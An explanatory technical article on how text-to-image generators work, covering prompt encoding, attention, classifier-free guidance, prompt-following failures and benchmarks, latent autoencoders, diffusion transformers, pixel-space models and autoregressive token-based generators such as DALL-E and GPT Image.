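Many recent generators encode the prompt with a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses Qwen3-VL, which joins an image encoder to a large language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for choosing Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL: its representations of text and images already correspond, it handles language about as well as a text-only model, and it can take in a picture that the user wants to edit. Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps the encoder's weights fixed during training and accepts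 prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens.

The newer encoders may not improve prompt following by much. When Lee and colleagues compared T5-XXL with Qwen3-VL and three other encoders, the older T5-XXL remained very competitive. They chose Qwen3-VL because it accepts images and handles many languages better.

Language models of this type also have drawbacks as encoders. They process text from left to right, so in "a bicycle painted red" the embedding for "bicycle" is computed without the word "red". Their last layer is specialised for predicting the next word. The first Qwen-Image used only that last layer. Krea 2 combines several layers and adds a few small ones that let information flow between words in both directions.

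### How each region uses the words

The denoiser treats the picture as a grid of small regions, each represented by a list of numbers. Attention is the calculation that lets every region draw on the words. From its own numbers, each region i computes a query qᵢ, a list of d numbers that indicates what it is looking for. Each token j supplies a key kⱼ, to compare with the queries, and a value vⱼ, the information it passes on. The weight of token j for region i is

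exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ·kⱼ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The weights for one region add up to 1. The region receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight, and adds this to its own numbers.

Take only the tokens "bicycle" and "lake", and let d be 4. The key for "bicycle" is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the key for "lake" is (0, 1, 0, 1). A region where a wheel is forming has the query (2, 0, 2, 0). Its product with the first key is 4, and dividing by √4 gives 2. Its product with the second key is 0. The weights are therefore e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 for "bicycle" and 0.12 for "lake". Suppose that one of the numbers in each value stands for redness, and that it is 0.9 for "bicycle", because the prompt called it red, and 0.1 for "lake". A region of ice, with the query (0, 2, 0, 2), gets the opposite weights:

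| Region | Weight on "bicycle" | Weight on "lake" | Redness received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Ice | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

The wheel gets most of the red, but the ice gets some too. A real network repeats the calculation with many sets of queries and keys, in many layers and at every denoising step, and each repetition can correct a leak or make it worse.

In the first Stable Diffusion, information flowed only from the words to the picture. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Krea 2 put the words and the regions of the picture into a single sequence in which every item can use information from every other, so the representation of the word "bicycle" can also change as a bicycle takes shape.

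### Guidance

Even with attention, a diffusion model tends to follow its prompt loosely. Guidance strengthens the prompt's effect by exaggerating the difference it makes. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two noise estimates:

prediction = unprompted + w · (prompted − unprompted)

If the network estimates the noise in one value as 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then w = 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.70. Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prompted estimate. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) write the formula with a w that is smaller by one. To get both estimates from one network, they deleted the caption from a random share of the training examples. For Qwen, that share is 10 per cent.

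An earlier method used a second network, a classifier that judged how well a noisy picture fitted its label, and pushed the picture in the direction that raised this probability. Ho and Salimans showed that a diffusion model already contains an equivalent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the prompt given the picture x is proportional to p(x | prompt) / p(x). Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the slope is

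∇ log p(prompt | x) = ∇ log p(x | prompt) − ∇ log p(x)

The terms on the right are the scores with and without the prompt, and a score is the estimated noise multiplied by −1/√(1−a). The difference between the two noise estimates therefore shows which changes would make the picture fit the prompt better. Following it with strength w steers the process towards a distribution proportional to

p(x) · p(prompt | x)ʷ

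Raising the exponent w makes pictures fit the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. Suppose the model considers two pictures equally likely when it has no prompt. One shows the whole bicycle from the side, and the prompt fits it with probability 0.9. In the other, snow half covers the bicycle, and the probability is 0.45. At w = 1 the first picture is twice as likely as the second, so the program would draw it 67 per cent of the time. At w = 5 it is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, and the program would draw it 97 per cent of the time. Almost every picture would then show an unmistakable red bicycle, and very few would show one half hidden by snow.

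This is only approximately true in practice. Ho and Salimans point out that the two estimates come from an imperfect network, and that their difference need not be the slope of any real probability.

Guidance also doubles the computation, because every step needs two runs of the network. Developers now try to train its effect into the weights. Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2 without guidance throughout the reinforcement-learning stage, in which reward models score the pictures. Early in that stage, unguided pictures came much closer to guided ones. An optional last stage trains a student model to produce the guided result with one run per step and in fewer steps. Qwen's training uses guidance to make the pictures that the reward models score, but then trains only the prompted estimate.

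### Why pictures depart from their prompts

A colour ends up on the wrong object when the encoder doesn't link it to the right word, or when attention lets it leak into neighbouring regions, as when the ice above picked up some red. Better captions and encoders have made this much rarer. On a 2023 test of colours, DALL-E 2 scored 59.2 per cent and DALL-E 3 scored 81.1 per cent. Crowded scenes can still cause the error. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial generators on a description of three buildings, each with its own wall colour, lantern and balcony. Hunyuan 3.0, from the Chinese company Tencent, put the wrong colours on one building's wall and window frames and scored 25.5 out of 100.

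Wrong counts have a different cause. Abdoli and colleagues note that no part of these networks explicitly represents "exactly four". If a prompt asks for four chairs, each region of the picture can draw on the word "chairs", but none tracks the total. A fifth chair looks as convincing as the other four, and the layout is largely fixed while the picture is still a blur. Web captions also seldom give numbers, so the training data contains few examples of counting. Miscounting was the most common prompt-following error for the two best generators in the test, Google's Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2. Over 48 difficult prompts, graders recorded nine such errors for Nano Banana Pro and eight for FLUX.2.

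Generators can ignore negation because the captions they learn from describe what a picture contains and rarely what it lacks. In "a room with no elephant", the token "elephant" still supplies a key and a value that regions of the picture can draw on. A rewriter can solve the problem by leaving the word out of the prompt. Users of Stable Diffusion can also enter "elephant" as a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that each step moves away from elephants. This works only where the program still runs the network twice per step. There is less evidence on how often current models ignore negation. Abdoli and colleagues had graders check for things the prompt prohibited, and do not list these among the common errors of any of the four generators. But their prompts were descriptions of photographs, which rarely need to prohibit anything.

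One concept in a prompt can also crowd out another. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, asked Stable Diffusion for a "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" and almost always got the castle but rarely a coaster. They suspected the training images were the cause. Photographs of the castle nearly all show the same white walls and towers against the Alps, while coasters vary in shape and colour.

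To test this, they trained two versions of Stable Diffusion to link a made-up name, "sks castle", to 120 photographs of Neuschwanstein. They did this with five sets of photographs, ranging from nearly identical to fairly varied views, and repeated the experiment with Machu Picchu and the Colosseum. They then combined each name with other things in 100 prompts. The more alike the photographs were, the more the new name tended to suppress the other thing in the prompt. Because the researchers varied the photographs themselves, this is good evidence that the similarity caused the suppression.

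Jeong and Lee collected 300 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had failed in this way. In 253 of them, the dominant concept already had the highest attention weight at the first denoising step, in the layers that work on the coarsest version of the picture. The weight on the other concept faded within a few steps. Stable Diffusion XL also failed on 85 per cent of these prompts, but all the models in the study are older open ones, so the result is weak evidence of how often the fault occurs in 2026.

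### How well current models follow prompts

GenEval, the standard test of 2023, has become too easy. Its roughly 550 prompts cover simple things, such as one or two objects, a count, a colour or a position, according to *FiRe* (2026). Scores have risen from 0.61 out of 1 at its launch to about 0.90. Even 0.90 understates how well the newest models do, because the grading software is outdated. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the original grader had failed and judged 190 of them correct. GenEval's successor, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten requirements each, according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026).

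Abdoli and colleagues tested image generators on 48 prompts, which they chose as the hardest of about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3. One prompt asked for four boys on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8 at a swimming pool, and only FLUX.2 got all the numbers right. Nano Banana Pro's narrow lead means little because each generator made only one picture per prompt, and the pictures were scored by a Gemini model, which Google makes, as it does Nano Banana Pro. The researchers did not check the model's scores against human ones.

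Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, went looking for the point at which the best models fail. Their 801 prompts include 23 dice that add up to 131, and a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every difficult requirement. For a count, a vision-language model draws a box around each object and checks the boxes, and an ordinary program then counts them. On 117 questions of this kind, the method agreed with human judges 91.5 per cent of the time, against 68.4 per cent when the researchers simply asked the model for the answer. These are the percentages of pictures that passed, overall and for four of the nine skills:

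| System | Overall | Quantity and precision | Text | Hidden calculation | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 30.4 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 24.3 | 62.2 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

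The scores don't measure performance on everyday requests, because the researchers chose difficult prompts. OpenAI's successive image models improved, scoring 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9. Images 2.6 was released after the test. The open-weight FLUX.1 dev and its successor FLUX.2 dev both scored 3.5. The comparison may overstate how well weak models did, because Hu and colleagues left out pictures in which the checker could not locate the objects, and weak models produced more of those.

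Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score without any change to the image model. The largest gain was in hidden calculation, where the prompt gives only the conditions and the system has to work out what to draw. For example, a language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and write them into the prompt. Some generators now do such reasoning themselves before they draw. Rewriting lowered the score for space and 3D from 18.4 to 12.5. The gain also depends on the rewriter. PromptEnhancer-32B, an open model built for the purpose, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

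GPT-6 Astra got the highest score without using an image generator. It wrote a web page whose code drew the picture, and a program can repeat an instruction exactly 23 times. An AI judge rated its pictures less attractive, giving them an average of 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

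## Compressed images and the networks that process them

The denoising loop works on any grid of numbers. The first diffusion models ran it on pixels, which took a lot of computation for large pictures. Since Stable Diffusion, most generators have run it on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and expanded the result to pixels at the end. This takes much less computation but damages small details, and in 2026 several developers returned to pixels.

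### Why pixels are expensive

A picture 512 pixels wide and high has 262,144 pixels, and the denoiser has to process all of them at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card. Making 50,000 pictures took about five days on an A100 card, or almost nine seconds each.

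Much of this computation goes into detail that viewers do not see. The simple training penalty used by Ho and colleagues gives such detail less weight, but the network still processes every pixel. Rombach and colleagues proposed using a separate network to remove the detail beforehand.

### Shrinking the picture first

That separate network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a picture into a latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into a picture. Training adjusts both until the restored picture closely matches the original.

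A penalty on pixel differences alone would blur fine detail. Rombach and colleagues therefore also compared the original and restored pictures using a network trained to recognise images, which responds more to shape and texture than to exact pixel values. They trained another network to tell restored patches from real ones, and penalised the decoder whenever that network succeeded. A mild further penalty kept the latent's numbers close to a bell curve around 0. This type of autoencoder is called a variational autoencoder, or VAE.

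Stable Diffusion's latent has four numbers, or channels, at each position, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. In version 1 the encoder also shrinks the width and height eightfold:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 latent values

The latent has 48 times fewer values. Each position covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so four numbers replace 192.

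Once the autoencoder is trained, its weights stay fixed. The program encodes each training picture, adds noise to the latent, and trains the denoiser to estimate that noise, using the same formulas as before. To generate a picture, it starts from a 64 × 64 × 4 field of noise, runs the denoising loop, and then runs the decoder once. Developers can reuse one autoencoder for many generators.

To find the best amount of shrinking, Rombach and colleagues trained generators on latents shrunk by factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32 along each side. Each generator had the same number of weights and training steps and used one A100 card. Factors of 4 and 8 gave the best results. With factors of 1 and 2, training was slow, and with 32, quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much of the image. After two million steps, the eightfold model's FID was 38 points lower (better)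 than the pixel model's. The experiment shows that latents work better when computing power is limited, but it did not test how good a pixel model could become with much more.

### What compression damages

The first Stable Diffusion compresses each 8-by-8 block of pixels into four numbers. A letter five pixels wide can fit inside a single block, so those four numbers have to encode its shape, colour and background. Compression distorts a large face much less because the face covers hundreds of blocks.

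Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, measured this damage without generating anything. They passed pictures through an autoencoder and back, then ran text-recognition software on 76,126 pieces of text and face-recognition software on 17,700 faces. A word counted only if every letter was right. For comparison, they also resized the pictures without compressing them. These are the results for the smallest class of words and faces:

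| Treatment | Words correct, 256-pixel pictures | Words correct, 1,024-pixel pictures | Face similarity, 256-pixel pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 86.1% | 95.2% | 0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder | 6.9% | 31.4% | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder | 36.3% | 74.9% | 0.43 |
| FLUX.1 dev autoencoder | 50.7% | 83.7% | 0.52 |

A face similarity of 1 means the software finds no difference. The scores approximate the best a generator using each autoencoder could do, since every picture it makes has to pass through the decoder. Latent models can also smooth out fine texture and distort colours.

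### Better autoencoders

The simplest improvement is to keep more numbers, or channels, per position. Esser and colleagues compared autoencoders with 4, 8 and 16 channels, all of which shrank each side of the image eightfold. Going from 4 to 16 cut the mean squared error of the restored pictures by more than half. They chose 16 for Stable Diffusion 3, which reduces the compression from 48-fold to 12-fold. A latent with more channels is harder to generate, and the increase helped mainly with larger denoisers.

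Developers also want a smaller grid, because most current denoisers compare every part of the picture with every other. Halving the grid's width and height cuts those comparisons to a sixteenth. *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore introduced autoencoders that shrink pictures far more than eightfold. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) tests how well such autoencoders preserve text, on about 3,000 pictures of documents. A score of 1 means that recognition software reads the same text before and after:

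| Autoencoder | Shrinking per side | Channels | Reduction in values | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 8 | 16 | 12-fold | 0.955 |
| Cosmos | 16 | 16 | 48-fold | 0.155 |
| Qwen, 64 channels | 16 | 64 | 12-fold | 0.924 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 16 | 128 | 6-fold | 0.954 |
| Qwen, 128 channels | 16 | 128 | 6-fold | 0.962 |
| Deep Compression | 32 | 32 | 96-fold | 0.069 |
| Qwen, 192 channels | 32 | 192 | 16-fold | 0.856 |

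Text in an image stays legible after compression if the compressed version keeps enough numbers in total, even on a coarse grid. Qwen's encoders also have a shortcut that rearranges pixels into channels and carries them past the first shrinking stages, so less detail is lost.

The Qwen team attributes much of its lead to training on documents and artificially rendered text, but its main experiments don't separate the effect of this data from the other changes. Wu and colleagues tested the data's effect separately on a smaller scale. Adding 230,000 text-rich pictures to the training set of an eightfold autoencoder for image tokens raised the share of words read correctly only from 26.0 to 27.5 per cent, and they concluded that design mattered more than data.

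An autoencoder can also restore pictures well but produce latents that are hard to generate. To prevent this, Qwen's training pulls the latent at each position towards the features computed for the same place by DINOv2, a network trained to represent what pictures show. The pull weakens later in training, when the autoencoder has to recover detail. When the researchers trained the same type of generator on different latents, it had an FID (lower is better) of 9.52 with Qwen's 64-channel latents, 10.29 with its 128-channel latents and 25.41 with those of FLUX.1 dev.

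Taking this idea to its limit ruins the text. One autoencoder in the comparison uses DINOv2 itself as the encoder. It had a better FID, 6.64, but a text score of only 0.039, even though its latents contain the same number of values as the pictures. DINOv2 learned to represent content, which depends little on the exact strokes.

*DiffusionBench* (2026) compared many VAEs independently of Qwen by training the same generator design on each one's latents. FLUX.2's VAE gave the best FID, 1.37, while those of the original Stable Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did worse.

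### The U-Net

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL use a denoiser called a U-Net, according to *Redirecting the Flow* (2026). The U-Net consists mainly of convolutions. A convolution computes each new number from a small window of neighbouring positions and uses the same weights everywhere, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image.

One convolution carries information only a short distance. The U-Net therefore shrinks the grid in stages, from 64 × 64 to 8 × 8 in the first Stable Diffusion. Each position on the smallest grid covers 64 × 64 pixels of the final picture, so a few layers can connect distant parts, such as a bicycle's front and back wheels. The second half of the network then expands the grid back to its original size.

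Shrinking the grid loses the exact position of edges, so at each size a shortcut copies the grid from the first half of the network to the matching stage of the second half. Attention layers between the convolutions add information from the prompt.

### The diffusion transformer

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the network design behind large language models. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image all use versions of this design.

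An eightfold autoencoder turns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a latent of 128 by 128 positions. Dividing the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. If each position has 16 channels, each patch is a list of 64 numbers. The first layer converts this list into a longer one, with 2,432 numbers in the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model, and adds a code for the patch's position. The following layers alternate between attention, which lets each patch use information from all the others, and a small network that processes each patch separately. The last layer converts every list back into 64 numbers, which are that patch's part of the estimate.

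The cost of attention grows with the square of the number of patches:

| How the program divides the picture | Patches | Pairs to compare in each attention calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024, one patch per pixel | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |
| 2,048 × 2,048, eightfold latent, 2 × 2 patches | 16,384 | 268 million |
| 1,024 × 1,024, eightfold latent, 2 × 2 patches | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 1,024 × 1,024, 32-fold latent, one patch per position | 1,024 | 1 million |

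A 16-fold latent with one patch per position also gives 4,096 patches, so a 16-fold autoencoder reduces attention computation only if the transformer still groups positions into patches. With 32-fold shrinking, people can train generators on small budgets. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports that Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan trained a generator of 1,024-pixel pictures with 333 million weights for about $300 of computing time.

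Transformers improve predictably as they get larger. When Esser and colleagues enlarged theirs to 8 billion weights, its error on pictures outside the training set fell steadily, with no sign of levelling off, and people gave higher ratings to models with lower error. But a transformer is not necessarily better than a U-Net. In their comparison on one collection of captioned pictures, a plain diffusion transformer did worse than a hybrid of the two designs.

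The way the network handled text made a large difference. The plain transformer put words and patches into one sequence and used the same weights for both. The hybrid learned faster at first, but a version with separate attention layers for the words overtook it. The best design kept the single sequence but used separate weights for words and patches. Each set of weights computes the queries, keys and values for its own kind of item, and attention then runs over the whole sequence. The researchers separated the weights because the numbers representing a word and those representing a patch of picture mean very different things.

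Joint processing makes long prompts expensive. Adding 1,000 text tokens to 4,096 patches raises the number of pairs from 17 million to 26 million.

### The return to pixels

A transformer can also take its patches directly from the pixels. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 768 numbers, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels again has 4,096 patches. The network then needs no autoencoder, so no decoder limits the detail it can draw.

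*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, describes a model that works directly on pixels. One layer converts patches of the noisy picture into the same kind of list of numbers that represents words, and a single transformer processes both. The 8-billion-weight version started from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, so it needs no separate text encoder. Each word can use information only from earlier items in the sequence, as in a language model, while each patch can use information from the whole sequence. A final layer estimates the clean pixels of every patch. The model was trained on 512-pixel pictures, then 1,024 and then 2,048. The full model takes about 50 steps to make a picture. It still uses a separate image encoder for reference pictures.

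HiDream.ai also trained a version with more than 200 billion weights. The report gives these scores, where higher is better. DPG tests long, detailed prompts, and the last column shows how accurately the models draw long English text.

| Model | Weights, including text encoder | GenEval | DPG | Long English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 8 billion | 0.90 | 89.8 | 0.979 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | over 200 billion | 0.92 | 90.3 | 0.982 |
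| Qwen-Image | 27 billion | 0.87 | 88.3 | 0.943 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 56 billion | 0.87 | 87.6 | 0.963 |
| GPT Image 2 | undisclosed | 0.89 | 86.0 | 0.960 |

The small model was weaker at editing, scoring 4.14 on one test against 4.27 for Qwen's editing model. Its developers ran these tests themselves, and GenEval no longer separates the best models well. Public voting gives some outside support, placing the model eighth when it entered Artificial Analysis's ranking in May 2026 under the code name Peanut. These results show that a pixel model can compete with much larger latent ones, but it's unclear whether working in pixels caused the improvement, because the report includes no latent version of the same model.

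Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, training the design of Alibaba's Z-Image once on latents and once on pixels, with the same data and computing power. The latent version learned faster and stayed ahead throughout, even though training used more than 20 billion pairs of images and texts. The researchers suspect that an autoencoder does more than save computation, because it has already learned regularities of pictures that a pixel model has to learn from scratch.

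They therefore trained the model on latents first, then converted the finished model to work on pixels. They trained the converted model on a mixture of real photographs and pictures from the latent model, because it learned slowly from photographs alone and picked up the latent model's faults, such as malformed letters, from generated pictures alone. It also did better when it estimated the clean picture instead of the velocity from noise to picture.

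The converted Z-Image took 4.56 seconds to make a 1,024-pixel picture, against 20.12 for the original, and scored about the same on following prompts and drawing text. Most of the speedup came from enlarging the patches to 32 by 32 pixels, which cut their number from 4,096 to 1,024. Switching to pixels made the model only 1.1 times faster. Going straight to the larger patches left visible faults, so the researchers first converted the model with 16-pixel patches. Patches of 64 pixels damaged fine detail.

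Removing the decoder saves a larger share of the time when there are few steps. A standard decoder takes about 92 milliseconds per picture, roughly a tenth of the 0.95 seconds that the four-step version of Z-Image takes. In the converted model, the small network that draws the pixels takes 6 milliseconds, and the four-step pixel version takes 0.20 seconds in total.

Pixel models may still benefit from compression inside the network. *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) shortens the list of numbers representing each patch towards the middle of the transformer and lengthens it again afterwards. This gave better pictures than merging neighbouring patches, the method used in earlier U-shaped pixel transformers.

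## Generators that build a picture from tokens

An autoregressive model produces a picture one piece at a time, each depending on the pieces before it, as a language model writes a sentence, whereas a diffusion model refines the whole picture at once. Developers first encode pictures as sequences of image tokens, which play the role of words. OpenAI used this method for the first DALL-E in 2021, switched to diffusion for DALL-E 2 and 3, and described GPT Image as autoregressive in 2025. Several recent generators combine the two methods.

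### A codebook for pictures

Treating every pixel as a token would take too much memory, and the model would use much of its capacity on relations between neighbouring pixels instead of on recognisable shapes, according to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*. OpenAI therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder shrinks a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 positions. At each position, the encoder scores all 8,192 entries of a codebook, a numbered list of visual elements learned during training. The number of the highest-scoring entry becomes the token. The decoder looks up each token's entry and turns the grid back into pixels.

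The picture is now a list of 1,024 whole numbers. Each takes 13 bits, so the list occupies 1,664 bytes, compared with 196,608 for the pixels. This compression loses accuracy because the encoder has to represent every part of every picture with one of the same 8,192 codebook entries. In OpenAI's examples, the restored pictures lost or distorted the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and the thin lines of a drawing. Codebooks still often keep token models from producing very detailed pictures, according to *MAR-GRPO* (2026).

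### How the first DALL-E drew

DALL-E's training sequences consisted of a caption, cut into at most 256 text tokens, followed by the 1,024 image tokens. The transformer learned to predict each token from the ones before it. It therefore gave a whole picture, with tokens z₁ to z₁₀₂₄, the probability

p(z₁ | prompt) · p(z₂ | prompt, z₁) · … · p(z₁₀₂₄ | prompt, z₁, …, z₁₀₂₃)

As in CLIP's training, the penalty for each position is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Guessing at random among 8,192 entries gives a penalty of about 9.0. The image tokens counted for seven eighths of the total penalty and the text tokens for one eighth.

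To make a picture, the program runs the transformer on the prompt and gets 8,192 probabilities for the first image token. It picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the transformer again for the next one. After 1,024 picks, the decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

A model that draws tokens avoids the blurry averages a denoiser produces. If the training pictures are a single black pixel and a single white pixel, a diffusion model starting from pure noise first estimates mid-grey. A token model with a two-entry codebook would give each colour a probability of one half and draw one, producing a pure black or white pixel in a single step. However, DALL-E could not go back and change a token after drawing it, whereas a diffusion model estimates the whole picture again at every step.

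Because some pictures came out badly, OpenAI generated 512 for each prompt. CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, then scored each picture against the prompt, and the program kept the best. This last stage is a search, but only among the pictures just generated. Quality scores rose as the number of candidates grew to 32, and improved less after that.

OpenAI compared DALL-E with DF-GAN, a leading earlier generator, on captions from a standard photograph collection. Panels of five people judged DALL-E's picture more realistic 90 per cent of the time and a better match to the caption 93 per cent of the time. Choosing the best of 512 candidates probably contributed to that lead. DALL-E's FID (lower is better) was within 2 points of the best earlier model's. When OpenAI slightly blurred both the real and the generated pictures, DALL-E led by about 6 points, which fits the idea that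 the codebook had lost fine detail. On a specialised collection of bird photographs, DALL-E trailed by nearly 40 points.

DALL-E could also continue an existing picture. The researchers gave it the tokens for the top part of an image, which showed a photograph of a cat, and a caption asking for the same cat as a sketch below. It filled in the remaining tokens with a sketch of a similar cat, though it did this unreliably. Current chat-based generators use the same principle when a user uploads a photograph and asks for a change.

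### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT Image

Unlike DALL-E, which by then used diffusion, the new generator is "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had already described the underlying chat model, GPT-4o, as a single network for text, sound and images. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) reports that the company trained its models on the joint distribution of online images and text, meaning they learned which pictures and words occur together and how pictures relate to one another.

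OpenAI has not explained how GPT Image turns tokens into pixels. One clue is in the announcement, which includes a sample picture of a woman writing on a whiteboard. The prompt dictates what she writes, including a diagram that runs from tokens to a transformer, then to diffusion, then to pixels, and a proposal to combine an autoregressive model with "a powerful decoder". The prompt is not a specification, but OpenAI seems unlikely to have invented these details.

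Outside researchers have looked for evidence of GPT-4o's design in its pictures. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) generated 10,000 pictures with a diffusion-based decoder and 10,000 with a purely autoregressive one, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion-based. However, it had only two labels, so it had to choose one of them even if the true design is something else.

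*VTBench* (2025) argues instead that GPT-4o uses a single autoregressive design with a high-capacity tokenizer, the component that converts pictures to and from tokens. Its main evidence is that GPT-4o turned unreadable lettering into sensible words even when the prompt asked for an exact copy. This suggests a language model influences the picture, but a system with a diffusion decoder could also make such corrections. Both findings fit an autoregressive model followed by diffusion, but that design remains unconfirmed.

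Less is known about the later versions. GPT Image 1.5 makes pictures up to four times faster than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), and OpenAI reports that Images 2.5 cut waiting time by up to a further 50 per cent from Images 2.0. Fewer tokens, a distilled decoder or better hardware could explain such gains. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and tools such as web search. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sources of training data and a test in which the models wrote their reasoning and an answer inside a picture. Neither card gives the architecture, so the label "autoregressive" is documented only for the 2025 original.

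### Dividing the work between two kinds of model

GLM-Image, a hybrid that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in January 2026, combines an autoregressive part with 9 billion weights and a diffusion decoder with 7 billion. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026) describes how they work together. The autoregressive part reads the prompt and generates a coarse grid of tokens, which sets the layout and the content of each area. The program enlarges this grid to the size that the decoder uses. A separate encoder processes any words meant to appear in the picture, so that the decoder receives the exact characters.

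The decoder then starts from noise, as in any flow-matching model, and uses the token grid and the characters as a guide at every step. Because the autoregressive part determines the layout, the researchers could leave that part unchanged and train only the decoder to produce the image in four steps.

*BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes an open autoregressive model from the software company Salesforce that generates 729 tokens for a picture resized to 384 by 384 pixels. Instead of the tokens alone, the diffusion model receives the long lists of numbers that the transformer computed for them, which can carry more information than a token chosen from a codebook. The whole system has only about 3 billion weights.

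Other hybrids have no codebook. In masked autoregressive models, a transformer processes the picture piece by piece, and a small flow-matching network turns the transformer's output for each piece into a latent. According to *MAR-GRPO*, this avoids the rounding errors of a codebook.

HunyuanImage 3.0 uses one transformer for both jobs. According to Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the company started from a language model with more than 80 billion weights. Only about 13 billion are active for any one token, because most layers contain 64 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only eight of them for each token. The experts in deeper layers became increasingly specialised in either text or images.

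The transformer predicts text one token at a time but makes the picture by diffusion. The diffusion runs on a latent, a compressed form of the image that an autoencoder makes 16 times smaller on each side. As in HiDream-O1-Image, each word can draw only on earlier items in the sequence, while each image patch can also draw on the whole picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) traces this kind of design to Transfusion, a 2024 model that trained one transformer both to predict the next text token and to remove noise from image patches.

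Before drawing, HunyuanImage 3.0 also predicts one token for the picture's size and one for its shape, so the user doesn't have to specify either. Tencent calls the whole framework autoregressive, although it doesn't predict image patches from a codebook. Readers therefore can't tell much from the word alone about how a system produces its pixels, which is one more reason for caution about GPT Image.

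### Coarse tokens first

Producing one token at a time is slow because each token needs its own run of the transformer. Doubling a picture's width and height quadruples the number of tokens. *NextFlow* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emu3 and Emu3.5, two recent models that predict tokens row by row, can take more than ten minutes to make a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

NextFlow, a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company ByteDance, takes five seconds to make a picture. It first predicts a tiny grid of tokens for the whole picture, then progressively finer grids. It predicts all the tokens of a grid in a single run, and each new grid adds detail to the earlier ones. As in a diffusion model, the layout comes before the detail. The researchers calculate that this takes a sixth of the computation of a diffusion transformer like Stable Diffusion 3's. Distilled diffusion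 models such as the four-step Z-Image are faster still, though they were timed on different hardware.

Errors build up in both kinds of token model. If a model makes a bad choice for one token in a thousand, a sequence of 1,024 tokens has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one bad choice, and a sequence of 4,096 has a 98 per cent chance. Many bad choices are harmless, but each one becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Training makes this worse because it uses sequences from real pictures, in which the earlier tokens are always right. NextFlow also samples the tokens of a grid independently, so neighbouring tokens can clash.

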